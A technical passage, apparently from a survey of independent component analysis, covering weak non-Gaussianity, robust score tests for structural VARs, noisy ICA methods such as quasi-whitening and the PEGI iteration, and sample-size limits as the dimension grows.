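For a contaminating Gaussian with standard deviation σ, χ² equals 1/(σ√(2 − σ²)) − 1 when σ is below √2, and is infinite otherwise. If the earlier example keeps its million samples and its contamination frequency of β = 0.0001, but σ is 1.2 instead of 10, then χ² is 0.11 and no method can pick the right matrix more than 52.4% of the time.

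Counting extreme values shows how rare large contamination can be and still be detected. The largest of n standard Gaussian values is close to √(2 ln n). If β = n^(−ρ), roughly n^(1 − ρ − 1/σ²) contaminated values lie beyond that point, and this number grows with n as long as ρ is below 1 − 1/σ². For σ = √2 the limit is 1/2, the original threshold. For σ = 10 it is 0.99, so even a source contaminated far less often than 1/√n eventually produces enough outliers to reveal its column of the mixing matrix.

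The exponential contamination in Sokol and colleagues' simulations also has an infinite χ², because its tail is heavier than any Gaussian's. In principle, the 1/√n rule breaks down for these sources at every ρ below 1 as the sample grows, but very slowly. With 50,000 samples and ρ = 0.6, a source has about 76 exponential values, and on average fewer than one of them lies beyond the Gaussian range. The rule therefore still describes such sources well at this sample size.

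A sparse source, which is usually near its centre and occasionally far from it, should therefore not be dismissed just because it is rarely active. The number of active samples and their size relative to the background both matter.

### Why ordinary confidence intervals fail

Econometricians have met the same problem with structural vector autoregressions (SVARs), which they often use to model several economic series at once. In an SVAR, today's values depend on past values and on a mixture of independent shocks, such as changes in oil supply and changes in demand. The shocks are the sources, and the mixing matrix describes their immediate effects. Many studies rely on non-Gaussian shocks to identify this matrix, and then report confidence intervals.

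Such intervals can be badly wrong when the shocks are close to Gaussian. Hoesch, Lee and Mesters (2024), in *Locally robust inference for non-Gaussian SVAR models*, call this weak non-Gaussianity. It is a form of weak identification, in which the model is identifiable in theory but the data contain too little information for the usual error estimates to hold.

Lee and Mesters (2023), in *Locally Robust Inference for Non-Gaussian Linear Simultaneous Equations Models*, illustrate the failure with two sources, one unknown angle and a source density known exactly to the analyst. They drew 5,000 data sets per setting from Student's t distributions and tested the true angle at the 5% level, so a sound test should reject it in 5% of data sets. The Wald test, which corresponds to the ordinary confidence interval, divides the difference between the estimated and true angles by the estimated standard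 error. The score test, described below, does not estimate the angle. The table gives the rejection rates of both tests and the smallest possible standard deviation of the estimated angle, computed from the Cramér–Rao bound.

| Degrees of freedom | Samples | Smallest standard deviation of the angle | Wald test rejects | Score test rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 250 | 16.0° | 25.3% | 4.4% |
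| 15 | 500 | 11.3° | 21.8% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 250 | 10.7° | 20.6% | 4.2% |
| 15 | 750 | 9.2° | 17.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 500 | 7.5° | 13.1% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 750 | 6.2° | 9.9% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 250 | 5.1° | 8.9% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 500 | 3.6° | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 750 | 3.0° | 6.1% | 5.3% |

The Wald test's error rate rises steadily with the standard deviation of the estimated angle, whichever combination of source and sample size produces it. The usual theory approximates the log-likelihood by a parabola around the true angle. But when two sources have the same symmetric distribution, a quarter turn only swaps them and changes a sign, so the log-likelihood repeats every 90 degrees and a parabola can describe it for at most 45 degrees on either side. When the standard deviation is 16 degrees, many estimates are far enough from the true angle that the approximation is poor. The test computes its standard error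 at the estimated angle, so the standard error no longer describes how much the estimate varies around the true angle.

More data help only if the sources are not exactly Gaussian. In a second experiment, Lee and Mesters made both sources Gaussian and used a Wald test that assumes a t distribution with five degrees of freedom. The test rejected the true angle in 37.5% of data sets with 200 samples and in 57% with 1,000.

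### Tests that keep their error rate

A score test starts from a hypothesised mixing matrix instead of an estimate. For two sources, the analyst unmixes the data with the hypothesised angle and averages ψ₁(s₁)s₂ − ψ₂(s₂)s₁ over the samples, where s₁ and s₂ are the outputs and ψ₁ and ψ₂ are the score functions of the sources. If the angle is right, the outputs are independent and the average should be close to zero. The analyst can compute the average's expected spread from the same outputs, so the test remains valid even if the data barely constrain the angle. A confidence set consists of all angles the test does not reject.

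In practice the score functions are unknown, so Lee and Mesters estimate them with splines, smooth curves made of polynomial pieces. They then subtract from the statistic any part that a small change in the source densities, or in other parameters such as scales, could have produced. Small errors in those estimates therefore have little effect on the result.

Exactly Gaussian sources need separate treatment because ψ(s) = s for a Gaussian, so the two terms of the statistic cancel and its variance is zero. With several angles, the information matrix is singular when only some combinations of them carry information. The procedure drops every combination whose estimated information falls below a tiny cutoff and adjusts the critical value to the number that remain.

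Weakly identified models then produce wide confidence sets, as they should. Lee and Mesters prove that when the sources are clearly non-Gaussian, the test reaches the best possible power in large samples among broad classes of tests. They also used it to estimate the effect of education on wages from 2,320 people, with growing up near a college as a source of outside variation in schooling. The 95% interval for the return to a year of education was 0.068 to 0.105, compared with 0.041 to 0.127 for a standard robust method that does not use non-Gaussianity.

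The simulations support the claim about error rates, with limits. In two-source models with 200 to 1,000 samples and ten different distributions, including the Gaussian, Lee and Mesters's score test rejected a true null hypothesis in 4.0% to 5.4% of data sets. Hoesch and colleagues extended the test to SVARs, and two versions of their test did so in 3.7% to 7.8% of data sets with two variables, one lag and 500 observations. A conventional Wald test based on fourth moments did so in 33% when the shocks were Gaussian and 24% when they followed a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, but in only about 5% when their distribution had two well-separated peaks.

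The error rate can still be too high when a model has many other parameters to estimate. With three variables, 12 lags and 200 observations, the ordinary least squares version of the test by Hoesch and colleagues rejected in up to 20.6% of data sets. In a five-variable model with 200 samples, one version of the test by Lee and Mesters reached 28.9%. The theory assumes that the number of variables stays fixed as the sample size grows, so it does not guarantee the error rate in these cases.

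The proof also covers only some near-Gaussian sources, those with densities of the form p(s)(1 + h(s)/√n), where h is bounded. Contamination with β = 1/√n fits this form only if the contaminating density never exceeds a fixed multiple of the Gaussian density, which excludes the rare large values discussed above. Lee and Mesters leave open whether any test can guarantee its error rate for all source distributions without unreasonable restrictions.

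### Two economic examples, and the role of independence

Hoesch and colleagues re-examined two published models to see how much non-Gaussianity contributes. The first describes wages and employment in the United States from 1970 to 2014. An earlier study had used conventional intervals and reported precise values for the elasticities, which measure how strongly labour supply and demand respond to wages. The robust 95% set was much wider. If demand responds strongly to wages, the supply elasticity lies between 0 and 0.3, but if demand responds weakly, almost any value in the range they searched, from 0 to 3, remains possible.

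The second model describes the world oil market from 1973 to 2009. Its non-Gaussian shocks were more informative. The analysis allowed the short-run response of oil supply to price to be as high as 0.1, but the robust 95% set stayed below 0.04. The same method gave very little information about the response of supply to general economic demand, with values ranging from 0 to about 0.22.

All these tests assume that the shocks are independent. Mesters and Zwiernik (2022), in *Non-Independent Components Analysis*, explain that this may fail in economics and finance because several shocks often become more volatile at the same time. Suppose that two independent Gaussian variables are multiplied by a common volatility, whose square is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. Each product is clearly non-Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis of 0.75. For 10,000 samples, the law 3/(nκ₄²) would suggest an interference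 of only 0.023. But the joint distribution is the same after every rotation, so the data contain no information about the angle.

An analyst can detect this case because the squares of the two outputs remain correlated at every angle. Hoesch and colleagues ran two tests of independence before each analysis, and neither test rejected independence. The p-values were 0.12 and 0.55 for the labour market and 0.35 and 0.47 for oil. The failure to reject is weak evidence of independence for the labour market, because that sample has only 178 quarters of data.

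### Which columns of the mixing matrix survive

When only some sources are close to Gaussian, only the separation among those sources suffers. Suppose we have 1,000 samples of a mixture of one Laplace source and two sources that follow a t distribution with 15 degrees of freedom. By the Cramér–Rao bound, the interference between the two t sources has a standard deviation of at least 0.14, or an angle of 8 degrees. The lower bound is 0.044 for leakage from the Laplace source into each t estimate, and 0.031 for leakage from each t source into the Laplace estimate.

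Errors in a column of A come from that source leaking into the estimates of the other sources. The Laplace column is therefore accurate to about 0.044 in the direction of each of the other two columns. If the t sources were exactly Gaussian, this figure would rise only to 0.045, but the error between their two columns would have no upper limit. The data would still accurately determine the plane those two columns span, but not the individual columns. An analyst can therefore keep the clearly non-Gaussian columns and treat the others as a single block.

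This requires knowing how many sources belong to the block. Cabello (2023) points out in *Robust Estimation of the non-Gaussian Dimension in Structural Linear Models* that rejecting normality for the data as a whole shows only that at least one source is non-Gaussian. Existing methods therefore test each estimated source separately or count the sources that contribute to the third or fourth cumulants of the data. *Two Gaussians, Too Many* (2026) proposes a bootstrap test.

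A normality test can detect that sources are non-Gaussian even when they are too close to Gaussian to separate accurately. If two symmetric sources each have a kurtosis two standard errors, or 2√(24/n), from zero, a test at the 5% level can just detect it. The law 3/(nκ₄²) then gives an interference of 0.18, or about 10 degrees, whatever the sample size. At a similar uncertainty in the table above, the Wald test rejected the truth about 20% of the time. Reducing the uncertainty to 5 degrees requires both sources to have a kurtosis about four standard errors from zero, and reducing it to 3 degrees requires nearly seven.

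## Estimating the mixing matrix when the data contain noise

Gaussian noise weakens identification because it makes the sources look more Gaussian. In the noisy model x = As + g, the noise g is independent of the sources and usually has an unknown covariance matrix Σ. If no source is Gaussian, the exact distribution of x still determines A, but estimating A can require many times more samples than it would without noise. The sources cannot be recovered exactly, even with the correct A.

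### Why fourth cumulants still reveal A

For a variable y with mean zero, the fourth cumulant is E[y⁴] − 3E[y²]². It equals the excess kurtosis κ₄ when y has variance one. Cumulants come from the power series of log E[exp(ity)], the logarithm of the characteristic function. The characteristic function of a sum of independent variables is the product of their characteristic functions, so their cumulants add. For a Gaussian, the logarithm is quadratic in t, so every cumulant above the second is zero.

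Gaussian noise therefore adds nothing to the fourth cumulant. In the earlier example of a Laplace source with noise of variance 0.25, the fourth cumulant stays at 3. The excess kurtosis falls only because it is the fourth cumulant divided by the squared variance, which the noise raises to 1.56.

The same holds in every direction of the data. Let aₖ be column k of A and u any vector. The fourth cumulant of the projection uᵀx is

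f(u) = κ₄(s₁)(uᵀa₁)⁴ + … + κ₄(s_d)(uᵀa_d)⁴

The noise covariance does not appear, so f depends only on the columns and the kurtoses of the sources. Forré proves identifiability without relying on kurtosis. If all the sources are non-Gaussian and no two columns of A are parallel, any two versions of the noisy model that give x the same distribution have the same columns, up to order, sign and scale, whatever the noise covariance. Comon's theorem allowed one Gaussian source, but the noisy version allows none, because a Gaussian source multiplied by its column can be treated as part of the Gaussian noise.

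### Sources with no Gaussian part

The distributions of the sources are harder to identify than the columns of A. Suppose a source is the sum of two independent parts, a variable that is −1 or 1 with equal probability and a standard Gaussian. An analyst can treat the whole sum as the source, or treat only the ±1 variable as the source and move the Gaussian part, multiplied by the source's column, into the noise. Both descriptions give exactly the same data, but because sources are conventionally scaled to unit variance, the column is √2 times longer in the first. With noise, A is therefore identifiable only up to the order, sign and length of its columns.

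Forré removes this ambiguity by requiring the sources to be Gaussian-free, which means that no source is the sum of a Gaussian and another independent variable. He proves that every random variable splits into a Gaussian-free part and an independent Gaussian part, and that the split is unique up to a constant shift. Two simple checks show that a variable is Gaussian-free:

- Its values do not cover the whole real line, as with uniform, ±1 and exponential sources.
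- Its characteristic function shrinks more slowly than that of any Gaussian, as with Laplace and Student's t sources.

The theorem assumes independent, non-constant, Gaussian-free sources, Gaussian noise and linearly independent columns of A. Any other description of the data that meets these conditions has the same columns up to order and scale, the same source distributions up to order, scale and shift, and the same noise covariance. The noise may be correlated across measurements, or absent in some directions. Forré points out that requiring Gaussian-free sources doesn't exclude any data, because one can always move the Gaussian parts of the sources into the noise and delete any source that was entirely Gaussian.

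This change of description can make a source look very different, but the data and the number of samples needed stay the same. In the earlier example of rare large values, each source is exactly a standard Gaussian plus a variable that is zero 99.99% of the time and otherwise Gaussian with variance 99. Moving the Gaussian part into the noise raises the source's excess kurtosis from 2.9 to about 30,000, but it also makes the noise variance 101 times the source variance.

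### Why ordinary whitening fails

Whitening uses the covariance of x, which under noise is AAᵀ + Σ instead of AAᵀ. Take the earlier example of two microphones, where A has columns (2, 2) and (3, 1), and add independent noise with variance 1 to each microphone. The covariance changes from

AAᵀ = [13, 7; 7, 5] to C = [14, 7; 7, 6]

After whitening with C, the cosine of the angle between the two columns is a₁ᵀC⁻¹a₂ / √((a₁ᵀC⁻¹a₁)(a₂ᵀC⁻¹a₂)) = 8/√(24 × 26) = 0.32, so the angle is 71 degrees. Without noise it would be 90 degrees.

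FastICA returns only perpendicular directions in the whitened space, so at least one of its two directions must be wrong by 9 degrees or more, even though the noise is only 7% of the variance at one microphone and 17% at the other. More samples do not reduce this error, because it comes from the true covariance and not from the sample. The bias vanishes if the noise shrinks as the sample grows. *Estimation of Independent Component Analysis Systems* (2025) allows for this case, which arises in SVARs, where the input to ICA is the residual of an earlier regression.

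If the analyst knows the noise covariance Σ, they can subtract it from the data covariance before whitening. Whitening works without this subtraction if Σ = ADAᵀ with D diagonal, because the noise is then equivalent to independent noise added to each source. Otherwise the analyst needs a matrix that can replace AAᵀ and does not depend on the noise.

### Quasi-whitening

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2012), in *Provable ICA with Unknown Gaussian Noise, and Implications for Gaussian Mixtures*, build such a matrix from the second derivatives of f. Up to a factor of 12, the matrix of second derivatives at a vector u is the sum of κ₄(sₖ)(uᵀaₖ)²aₖaₖᵀ over all sources. It has the form ADAᵀ with D diagonal. If all the kurtoses have the same sign, the matrix (or its negative) can be factored as BBᵀ. Multiplying the data by B⁻¹ then changes the mixing matrix to B⁻¹A, whose columns are perpendicular but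 may differ in length, so the paper calls the step quasi-whitening.

In the microphone example, suppose that both sources have the same kurtosis and that u = (1, 0). Apart from a constant factor, the matrix is

4a₁a₁ᵀ + 9a₂a₂ᵀ = [97, 43; 43, 25]

Transforming the data with this matrix instead of C puts the columns at exactly 90 degrees to each other, with lengths 1/2 and 1/3. The columns are then the directions in which the absolute value of a projection's fourth cumulant has a local maximum, as in noiseless ICA.

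The remaining task is to find all the peaks. Arora and colleagues warn that when an algorithm extracts directions one by one, errors can grow exponentially from the first to the last. Their algorithm therefore uses the restricted search only to find a starting point, then searches again in the full space, which keeps the error in each direction small.

The paper gives the details for ±1 sources, for which the data form a mixture of 2ᵈ identical Gaussian clouds. Its method recovers A and Σ to within any chosen error. The running time and number of samples are polynomial in the dimension, the inverse of the error, the sizes of A and Σ, and the inverse of A's smallest eigenvalue. Recovering Σ requires the true lengths of A's columns, which can be found here because a ±1 source is known to have an excess kurtosis of −2. The method extends to other independent sources if they all have negative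 excess kurtosis.

It fails when the signs differ. If the first microphone source is Laplace and the second uniform, the matrix above becomes 12a₁a₁ᵀ − 10.8a₂a₂ᵀ = [−49.2, 15.6; 15.6, 37.2]. This matrix has one negative and one positive eigenvalue, so neither it nor its negative can be written as BBᵀ.

### Decorrelation that allows kurtosis of either sign

Belkin, Rademacher and Voss (2013), in *Blind Signal Separation in the Presence of Gaussian Noise*, cancel the signs by using the fourth cumulants twice. They collect the joint fourth cumulants of all measurements in a four-way table Q. Combining Q with any matrix M, by multiplying its entries by those of M and summing over two of the four indices, gives ADAᵀ, where the diagonal entry of D for source k is κ₄(sₖ)aₖᵀMaₖ. The procedure has four steps:

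1. Combine Q with the identity matrix. The diagonal entries are κ₄(sₖ)|aₖ|², with mixed signs.
2. Invert the resulting matrix and call the inverse M. For this M, aₖᵀMaₖ equals 1/(κ₄(sₖ)|aₖ|²).
3. Combine Q with M. The kurtoses cancel and the diagonal entries become 1/|aₖ|², which are all positive.
4. Factor the result as BBᵀ and multiply the data by B⁻¹.

With the two microphones, the matrix in step 3 is a₁a₁ᵀ/8 + a₂a₂ᵀ/10 = [1.4, 0.8; 0.8, 0.6] for any nonzero kurtoses. Any search for the peaks of the fourth cumulant can then be used.

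The paper assumes a square, invertible A and gives an explicit sample bound. Suppose one wants the cosine of the angle between any two transformed columns to be at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Then it is enough for n to be a constant multiple of

(d¹⁰c¹⁶ / (ε²δ)) × (κ²ₘₐₓ/κ⁴ₘᵢₙ) × (μ₈ + σ_g⁸/σ_A⁸)

Here c is the condition number of A (its largest singular value divided by its smallest), κₘₐₓ and κₘᵢₙ are the largest and smallest absolute kurtoses, and μ₈ is the largest eighth moment of a source. The last term compares σ_g, the largest standard deviation of the noise in any direction, with σ_A, the smallest singular value of A.

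This bound is a worst-case guarantee and a poor forecast. With ten dimensions, a condition number of 3 and ε = 0.1, the factor d¹⁰c¹⁶/ε² alone is about 4 × 10¹⁹. The bound also covers only the decorrelation step, so it excludes any error from the later search. Its dependence on kurtosis is more informative. When all sources have the same absolute kurtosis, the middle factor is 1/κ₄², as in the error law for nearly Gaussian sources.

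### The pseudo-Euclidean iteration

In a finite sample, the estimated matrix in step 3 may have a negative eigenvalue even when the true matrix has none, and the factoring fails. Voss, Belkin and Rademacher (2018), in *A Pseudo-Euclidean Iteration for Optimal Recovery in Noisy ICA*, avoid the factoring. They take C = ADAᵀ from the second derivatives of f, where D is diagonal and its entries |aₖ|²κ₄(sₖ) can be positive or negative, and define the product of two vectors u and v as uᵀC⁻¹v. The columns of A are perpendicular under this product. It is called pseudo-Euclidean because the product of a vector with itself can be negative.

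The algorithm, PEGI, starts from a random unit vector u. At each step it replaces u with the gradient of f at C⁻¹u and rescales the result to length one. To see why this works, write u as a weighted sum of the columns, with weight αₖ on aₖ. Up to a common factor, one step changes the weights to

αₖ³ / (|aₖ|⁶κ₄(sₖ)²)

Repeated cubing makes one weight dominate, as in FastICA, and the signs of the kurtoses no longer matter. After finding a column, the algorithm computes the matching row of A⁻¹ from C and uses that row to exclude the column from later searches.

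Voss and colleagues assume that the noise is Gaussian, that the mixing matrix has linearly independent columns, and that the number of sources is known and no larger than the number of measurements. They prove that with exact cumulants the iteration converges cubically to a column from almost every starting point, so the number of correct digits roughly triples at each step. The theorem gives no error bound for a finite sample.

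PEGI was tested on 14-dimensional data with seven kinds of source, each used twice, and 100 random mixing matrices per setting. With enough samples, PEGI followed by the optimal unmixing described below recovered the sources better than FastICA and JADE, another standard algorithm based on fourth cumulants. Both FastICA and JADE remained biased however large the sample. PEGI needed more samples than they did to work well, because it relies more heavily on accurate fourth-order statistics, but it needed fewer than an earlier version with a separate decorrelation step. The sources included a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose fourth moment is infinite, so the good results extend somewhat beyond the cases the theory covers.

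The weights also reveal a weakness. Because each is divided by κ₄(sₖ)², a source whose kurtosis is close to zero gets a very large factor, and in a sample that factor is mostly estimation error. Kumar, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Keep or toss?*, report that even a few sources with zero kurtosis can derail kurtosis-based methods. They replace f with

log E[exp(iuᵀx)] + log E[exp(−iuᵀx)] + uᵀCov(x)u

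Gaussian noise contributes −uᵀΣu to the two logarithms together and +uᵀΣu to the last term, so it cancels. The second derivatives again have the form ADAᵀ, so the same iteration applies. The sources need only a finite variance. In simulations, this function did better than kurtosis when the noise was strong or some sources had zero kurtosis. Kumar and colleagues found no method that works best on all data, so they also proposed an independence score for choosing between fits.

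Fourth cumulants can be unnecessary when several data sets share the same A but differ in the strengths of their sources, as brain scans of different people might. Xu, Parkkonen and colleagues (2026) show in *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* that covariances alone can then identify A, even if the sources depend on each other. Their basic model has no noise. But if the sources are uncorrelated and the noise covariance is the same in every data set, subtracting one data set's covariance from another's removes the noise and leaves a matrix of the form ADAᵀ, where D is diagonal. Two such differences determine A, even for Gaussian sources, if the ratio of the corresponding diagonal entries of the two D matrices is different for each source.

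### How many more samples noise requires

Suppose each source picks up independent Gaussian noise with variance σ². Its fourth cumulant stays the same and its variance grows to 1 + σ², so its excess kurtosis becomes

κ₄ / (1 + σ²)²

For nearly Gaussian, symmetric sources, the number of samples needed for a given error is proportional to 1/κ₄², so noise of variance σ² multiplies it by (1 + σ²)⁴. When noise and signal have equal variance, the factor is 16. Estimating the angle between two sources with κ₄ = 0.3 to within about 5 degrees then requires roughly 68,000 samples, compared with 4,300 without noise. In the earlier example with 768 sources of that kurtosis, the minimum number of samples rises from 2.6 million to 41 million.

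The formula applies only when the noise is added to the sources, so that x = A(s + n), and the entries of n are independent with equal variance σ². *Blind source separation in 3rd generation gravitational-wave detectors* (2024) notes that one can treat this case as noiseless ICA with s + n as the sources. The noise in x then has covariance σ²AAᵀ. Sensor noise seldom has this covariance, though it does if A is a rotation and the noise is independent and equally strong across sensors.

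The effect of sensor noise g depends on A⁻¹g, the noise after unmixing. In the microphone example, the columns (2, 2) and (3, 1) are only 27 degrees apart, so unmixing amplifies the noise relative to the signal. At the microphones, the noise has variance 1 and the signals have variances of 13 and 5. After unmixing, the noise has variances of 0.625 and 0.5, and the sources have variance 1. The two unmixed noise terms have a correlation of −0.89, so (1 + σ²)⁴ is only a rough guide. The bound by Belkin and colleagues behaves similarly, because its noise term grows with the fourth power of the noise variance and depends on the smallest singular value of A.

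Estimation needs even more samples if the analyst does not know the form of the noise covariance Σ. Symmetric FastICA averages two estimates of the same angle, but this relies on whitening. When Σ is completely unknown, each leak needs its own estimate. For nearly Gaussian sources of equal kurtosis, the smallest possible variance is then 6/(nκ₄²) instead of 3/(nκ₄²), where κ₄ is the noisy kurtosis. At equal signal and noise, the analyst needs 32 times as many samples in total as in the noiseless problem.

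The factor (1 + σ²)⁴ is a limit for sources close to Gaussian. The table compares it with the exact increase for symmetric FastICA with the kurtosis contrast, using the variance formula given earlier and assuming noise of the form A(s + n).

| Noise variance σ² | (1 + σ²)⁴ | t distribution, 24 degrees of freedom | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 16 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
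| 2 | 81 | 55 | 13.9 |

Noise increases the kurtosis contrast's error relatively little for Laplace sources, because the contrast uses them inefficiently even without noise. Noise lowers the sixth moment along with the kurtosis, which partly makes up for the loss. Noise degrades the best possible method more. At σ² = 1, the source information J of a Laplace source drops from 2 to about 1.04, and the Cramér–Rao bound rises 18-fold, from 0.67/n to about 12/n, largely because noise rounds off the density's sharp peak. The gap between algorithms therefore narrows, since the kurtosis contrast, at 14.4/n, is now close to the bound.

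### Recovering the sources

Even with A known exactly, applying its inverse gives A⁻¹x = s + A⁻¹g. The noise remains, and since it is independent of the sources, nothing in the data shows how much of a given value is noise. Voss and colleagues therefore ask for the best linear estimate, meaning the one with the highest ratio of signal variance to the combined variance of interference and noise. For source k it is

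aₖᵀCov(x)⁻¹x

and any multiple of it is equally good. The formula needs only the covariance of the data and the direction of the column, both of which the analyst can estimate. The choice of how much Gaussian variance to assign to the source and how much to the noise affects the value of the ratio, so one cannot compute the ratio from the data. But it does not affect which estimate is best.

For the first microphone source, the best estimate is 0.69s₁ + 0.23s₂ plus noise with variance 0.16. Its ratio of signal to interference and noise is 2.2, compared with 1.6 for the inverse of A. The best estimate contains a third as much of the second source as of the first because, relative to the signal, removing that interference would add more noise than the interference it removes. Low interference is therefore no longer a reliable sign of accurate source estimates, although it still measures the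 accuracy of the estimated A.

This also explains why ordinary FastICA often recovers noisy sources better than the inverse of the true mixing matrix. In the whitened space, the best direction for recovering a source is that source's own column, whereas the inverse uses the direction perpendicular to the other column. These two directions are 19 degrees apart in the example. FastICA forces its directions to be perpendicular to each other, so each ends up about halfway between the best direction and the one the inverse uses, with a ratio of about 2.0 for the first source. In *On the Relation Between ICA and MMSE Based Source Separation*, Loesch and Yang compare the ICA solution with the inverse and with the estimate that minimises the mean squared error when the noise is small.

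A nonlinear estimate can do better still if the sources are strongly non-Gaussian. For a ±1 source with noise of variance 0.25, the best linear estimate has a mean squared error of 0.20. Taking the sign of the noisy value is correct in 97.7% of samples and has a mean squared error of 0.09. Such methods need the distribution of the source and the variance of the noise. The data determine both if the source is Gaussian-free, by Forré's theorem. Even then, the methods make some errors, because the noise occasionally carries a value past zero.

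### Noise that is not Gaussian

The cumulant methods generally fail if the noise has nonzero fourth cumulants, since these mix with those of the sources. *Deconvolution with unknown noise distribution is possible for multivariate signals* (Gassiat, Le Corff and Lehéricy, 2020) shows that identification is still possible if the measurements can be split into two known blocks, with the noise in one block independent of the noise in the other. The noise must also be independent of the signal, but it can otherwise have any distribution.

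The argument uses the fact that the signal links the blocks but the noise does not. Let Φ(t₁, t₂) be the characteristic function of the data, with t₁ for the first block and t₂ for the second. The noise multiplies it by a function of t₁ and a function of t₂. Both cancel in the ratio

Φ(t₁, t₂) / (Φ(t₁, 0)Φ(0, t₂))

so the ratio is the same for the noisy data as for the signal alone, wherever the denominator is not zero. Gassiat and colleagues prove that two further conditions are enough to recover the signal's distribution from this information. The signal must have lighter tails than a Gaussian, and the two blocks of the signal must depend on each other in a way that leaves no independent noise hidden in it. The data then determine the distributions of both signal and noise, up to a constant shift.

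In noisy ICA, the signal is As, and the dependence condition requires every source to reach both blocks, so each column of A must have a non-zero entry in each block. If the blocks are two microphones, for example, a source that reaches only one of them looks exactly like that microphone's own noise. Once the distribution of As is known, A is identifiable by Comon's theorem if it is square and invertible.

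The condition on the tails allows bounded sources, such as uniform and ±1 sources, but excludes Laplace, exponential and Student's t sources, and so most of the spiky signals for which people use ICA. *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021) extends the theorem to heavier tails, again without assuming anything about the shape of the noise distribution. But it requires that no projection of the signal contain a Gaussian part, which is Forré's Gaussian-free condition applied in every direction. *Deconvolution of repeated measurements corrupted by unknown noise* (2024) treats repeated noisy measurements of the same signal. In simulations, its estimator performed well with only 500 samples, and also for signals whose tails were too heavy for its theory.

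These results allow Gaussian noise to be correlated across all the measurements, but require noise with an unknown distribution to be independent between the blocks. A non-Gaussian disturbance that reaches both blocks, such as electrical hum picked up by every microphone, counts as an additional source. If there are already as many sources as measurements, the mixture then has more sources than measurements.

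## Choosing the sample size and the algorithm as the dimension grows

With d fixed, the interference between two sources has a variance of some constant divided by n. When d grows too, each estimated direction can err towards d − 1 others, and the squared errors add up to a constant times d/n. Auddy and Yuan prove that no method can avoid this cost. They work with whitened data, so that A is orthogonal, and measure the error of a column by the sine of the angle between its true and estimated directions. Their sources have slightly more than eight finite moments and an excess kurtosis that is neither close to zero nor very large. For any method, some mixing matrix and some sources in this class lead to an expected error of at least

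c · min(√(d/n), 1)

where c is a constant. An error of ε therefore requires about d/ε² samples. For 768 sources and ε = 0.1 (about 6 degrees), this is 76,800 before constants.

The d comes from a standard counting argument. In d dimensions, one can choose exponentially many directions that are all between ε and about 2ε apart. Each sample provides information of order ε² about which direction is correct, and identifying the correct one takes information of order d, so nε² must be at least of order d.

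### Why maximising the sample kurtosis fails below d²

Many ICA algorithms look for the direction u in which the measured kurtosis of uᵀx is largest. One candidate is the direction of a single sample, u = x₁/|x₁|. In whitened data |x₁|² is close to d, so this sample adds about d²/n to the average of (uᵀx)⁴. The other samples contribute about 3, as they would for a Gaussian. The measured excess kurtosis in this direction is therefore about d²/n, whatever the sources are.

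With 768 Laplace sources and 100,000 samples, that is 5.9, almost twice the true value of 3 along each column of A. The direction is also useless as an estimate of any column. The cosine of the angle between it and a column is roughly the sample's value of that source divided by √d, so even the closest of the 768 columns is typically about 80 degrees away.

Auddy and Yuan prove that if n is below a constant times d², the measured kurtosis is wrong by at least 4 in some direction, and the direction that maximises the measured kurtosis approaches perpendicular to every column of A as d grows. This is possible even though the columns form a complete set of axes, because a vector in high dimensions can have a tiny component along each of them.

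The theorem concerns only the highest peak. Lower peaks near the true columns may survive when n is below d², but an algorithm would have to start near one to find it. The calculation also suggests that strongly non-Gaussian sources need fewer samples, because a source's own peak rises above the spurious ones once n exceeds something like d²/κ₄.

### A robust estimate that reaches the limit

The trouble comes from averaging fourth powers, since a few large values can dominate the result. Auddy and Yuan replace the average with an estimator developed by the statistician Olivier Catoni. For a given direction u, it finds the number θ that solves

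Σ ψ(α((uᵀxᵢ)⁴ − θ)) = 0

where α is a scale constant. If ψ(x) were x, θ would be the ordinary average. Catoni's ψ is close to x for small values but can grow as slowly as a logarithm for large ones, so no single sample has much influence. The error exceeds a constant times √(log(1/t)/n) with probability at most 2t. One can therefore make the failure probability exponentially small in d and still have an error of order √(d/n).

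This is accurate enough to bound the error in all directions at once. Auddy and Yuan choose a grid of at most 9ᵈ directions, so that every possible direction lies near one of them, and estimate the fourth moment along each. They then fit a table of fourth moments to these estimates, allowing only tables built from d perpendicular directions with one kurtosis each, as the model requires. The directions of the best-fitting table are the estimated columns. Their error is of order √(d/n) once n exceeds a constant times d, so d/ε² samples are sufficient as well as necessary. But nobody could run this method at d = 768, where the grid could have up to about 10⁷³³ directions.

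### The limit for fast algorithms

Auddy and Yuan study what practical methods can achieve by analyzing low-degree polynomial algorithms, whose output is a polynomial in the data of degree at most a constant times log d. This class includes power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix. In many related problems, the best algorithms in the class do as well as the best fast methods known. Auddy and Yuan prove that no algorithm in the class can reduce the error below a fixed constant if n is less than a constant times d²/(log d)¹⁰.

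The proof turns estimation into a test between two mixing matrices. For any orthogonal matrix P, there is another, Q, that differs from P by a 45-degree error in some column but is almost indistinguishable from it using low-degree polynomials. Suppose an algorithm in the class could estimate the first column as â₁. Then (â₁ᵀx)⁴ − (p₁ᵀx)⁴, where p₁ is the first column of P, would be a low-degree polynomial. It would be close to zero if P were the true matrix and often large if Q were, which contradicts the choice of Q.

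The theorem describes growth rates, and its formula gives no useful bound at realistic sizes. At d = 768, (log d)¹⁰ is about 170 million, so d²/(log d)¹⁰ is less than one sample. Ignoring constants, the formula exceeds the simple requirement of d samples only when d is above 10¹⁵. The useful part is the exponent of d, which matches what the best general fast methods need.

### A better starting point for FastICA

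A random unit vector has an overlap of about 1/√d with any given column, or 0.036 for d = 768. Its overlap with the closest of the 768 columns is about 0.12. Restarting helps little, because the best overlap among L random starts grows only as √((log d + log L)/d). Reaching an overlap of 0.5 would take more than 10⁴⁰ restarts.

Auddy and Yuan therefore compute a starting point from the data. They take the four-way table of fourth cumulants and combine it with a random Gaussian matrix G over two of its indices, which gives

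Σ κ₄(sₖ)(aₖᵀGaₖ)aₖaₖᵀ

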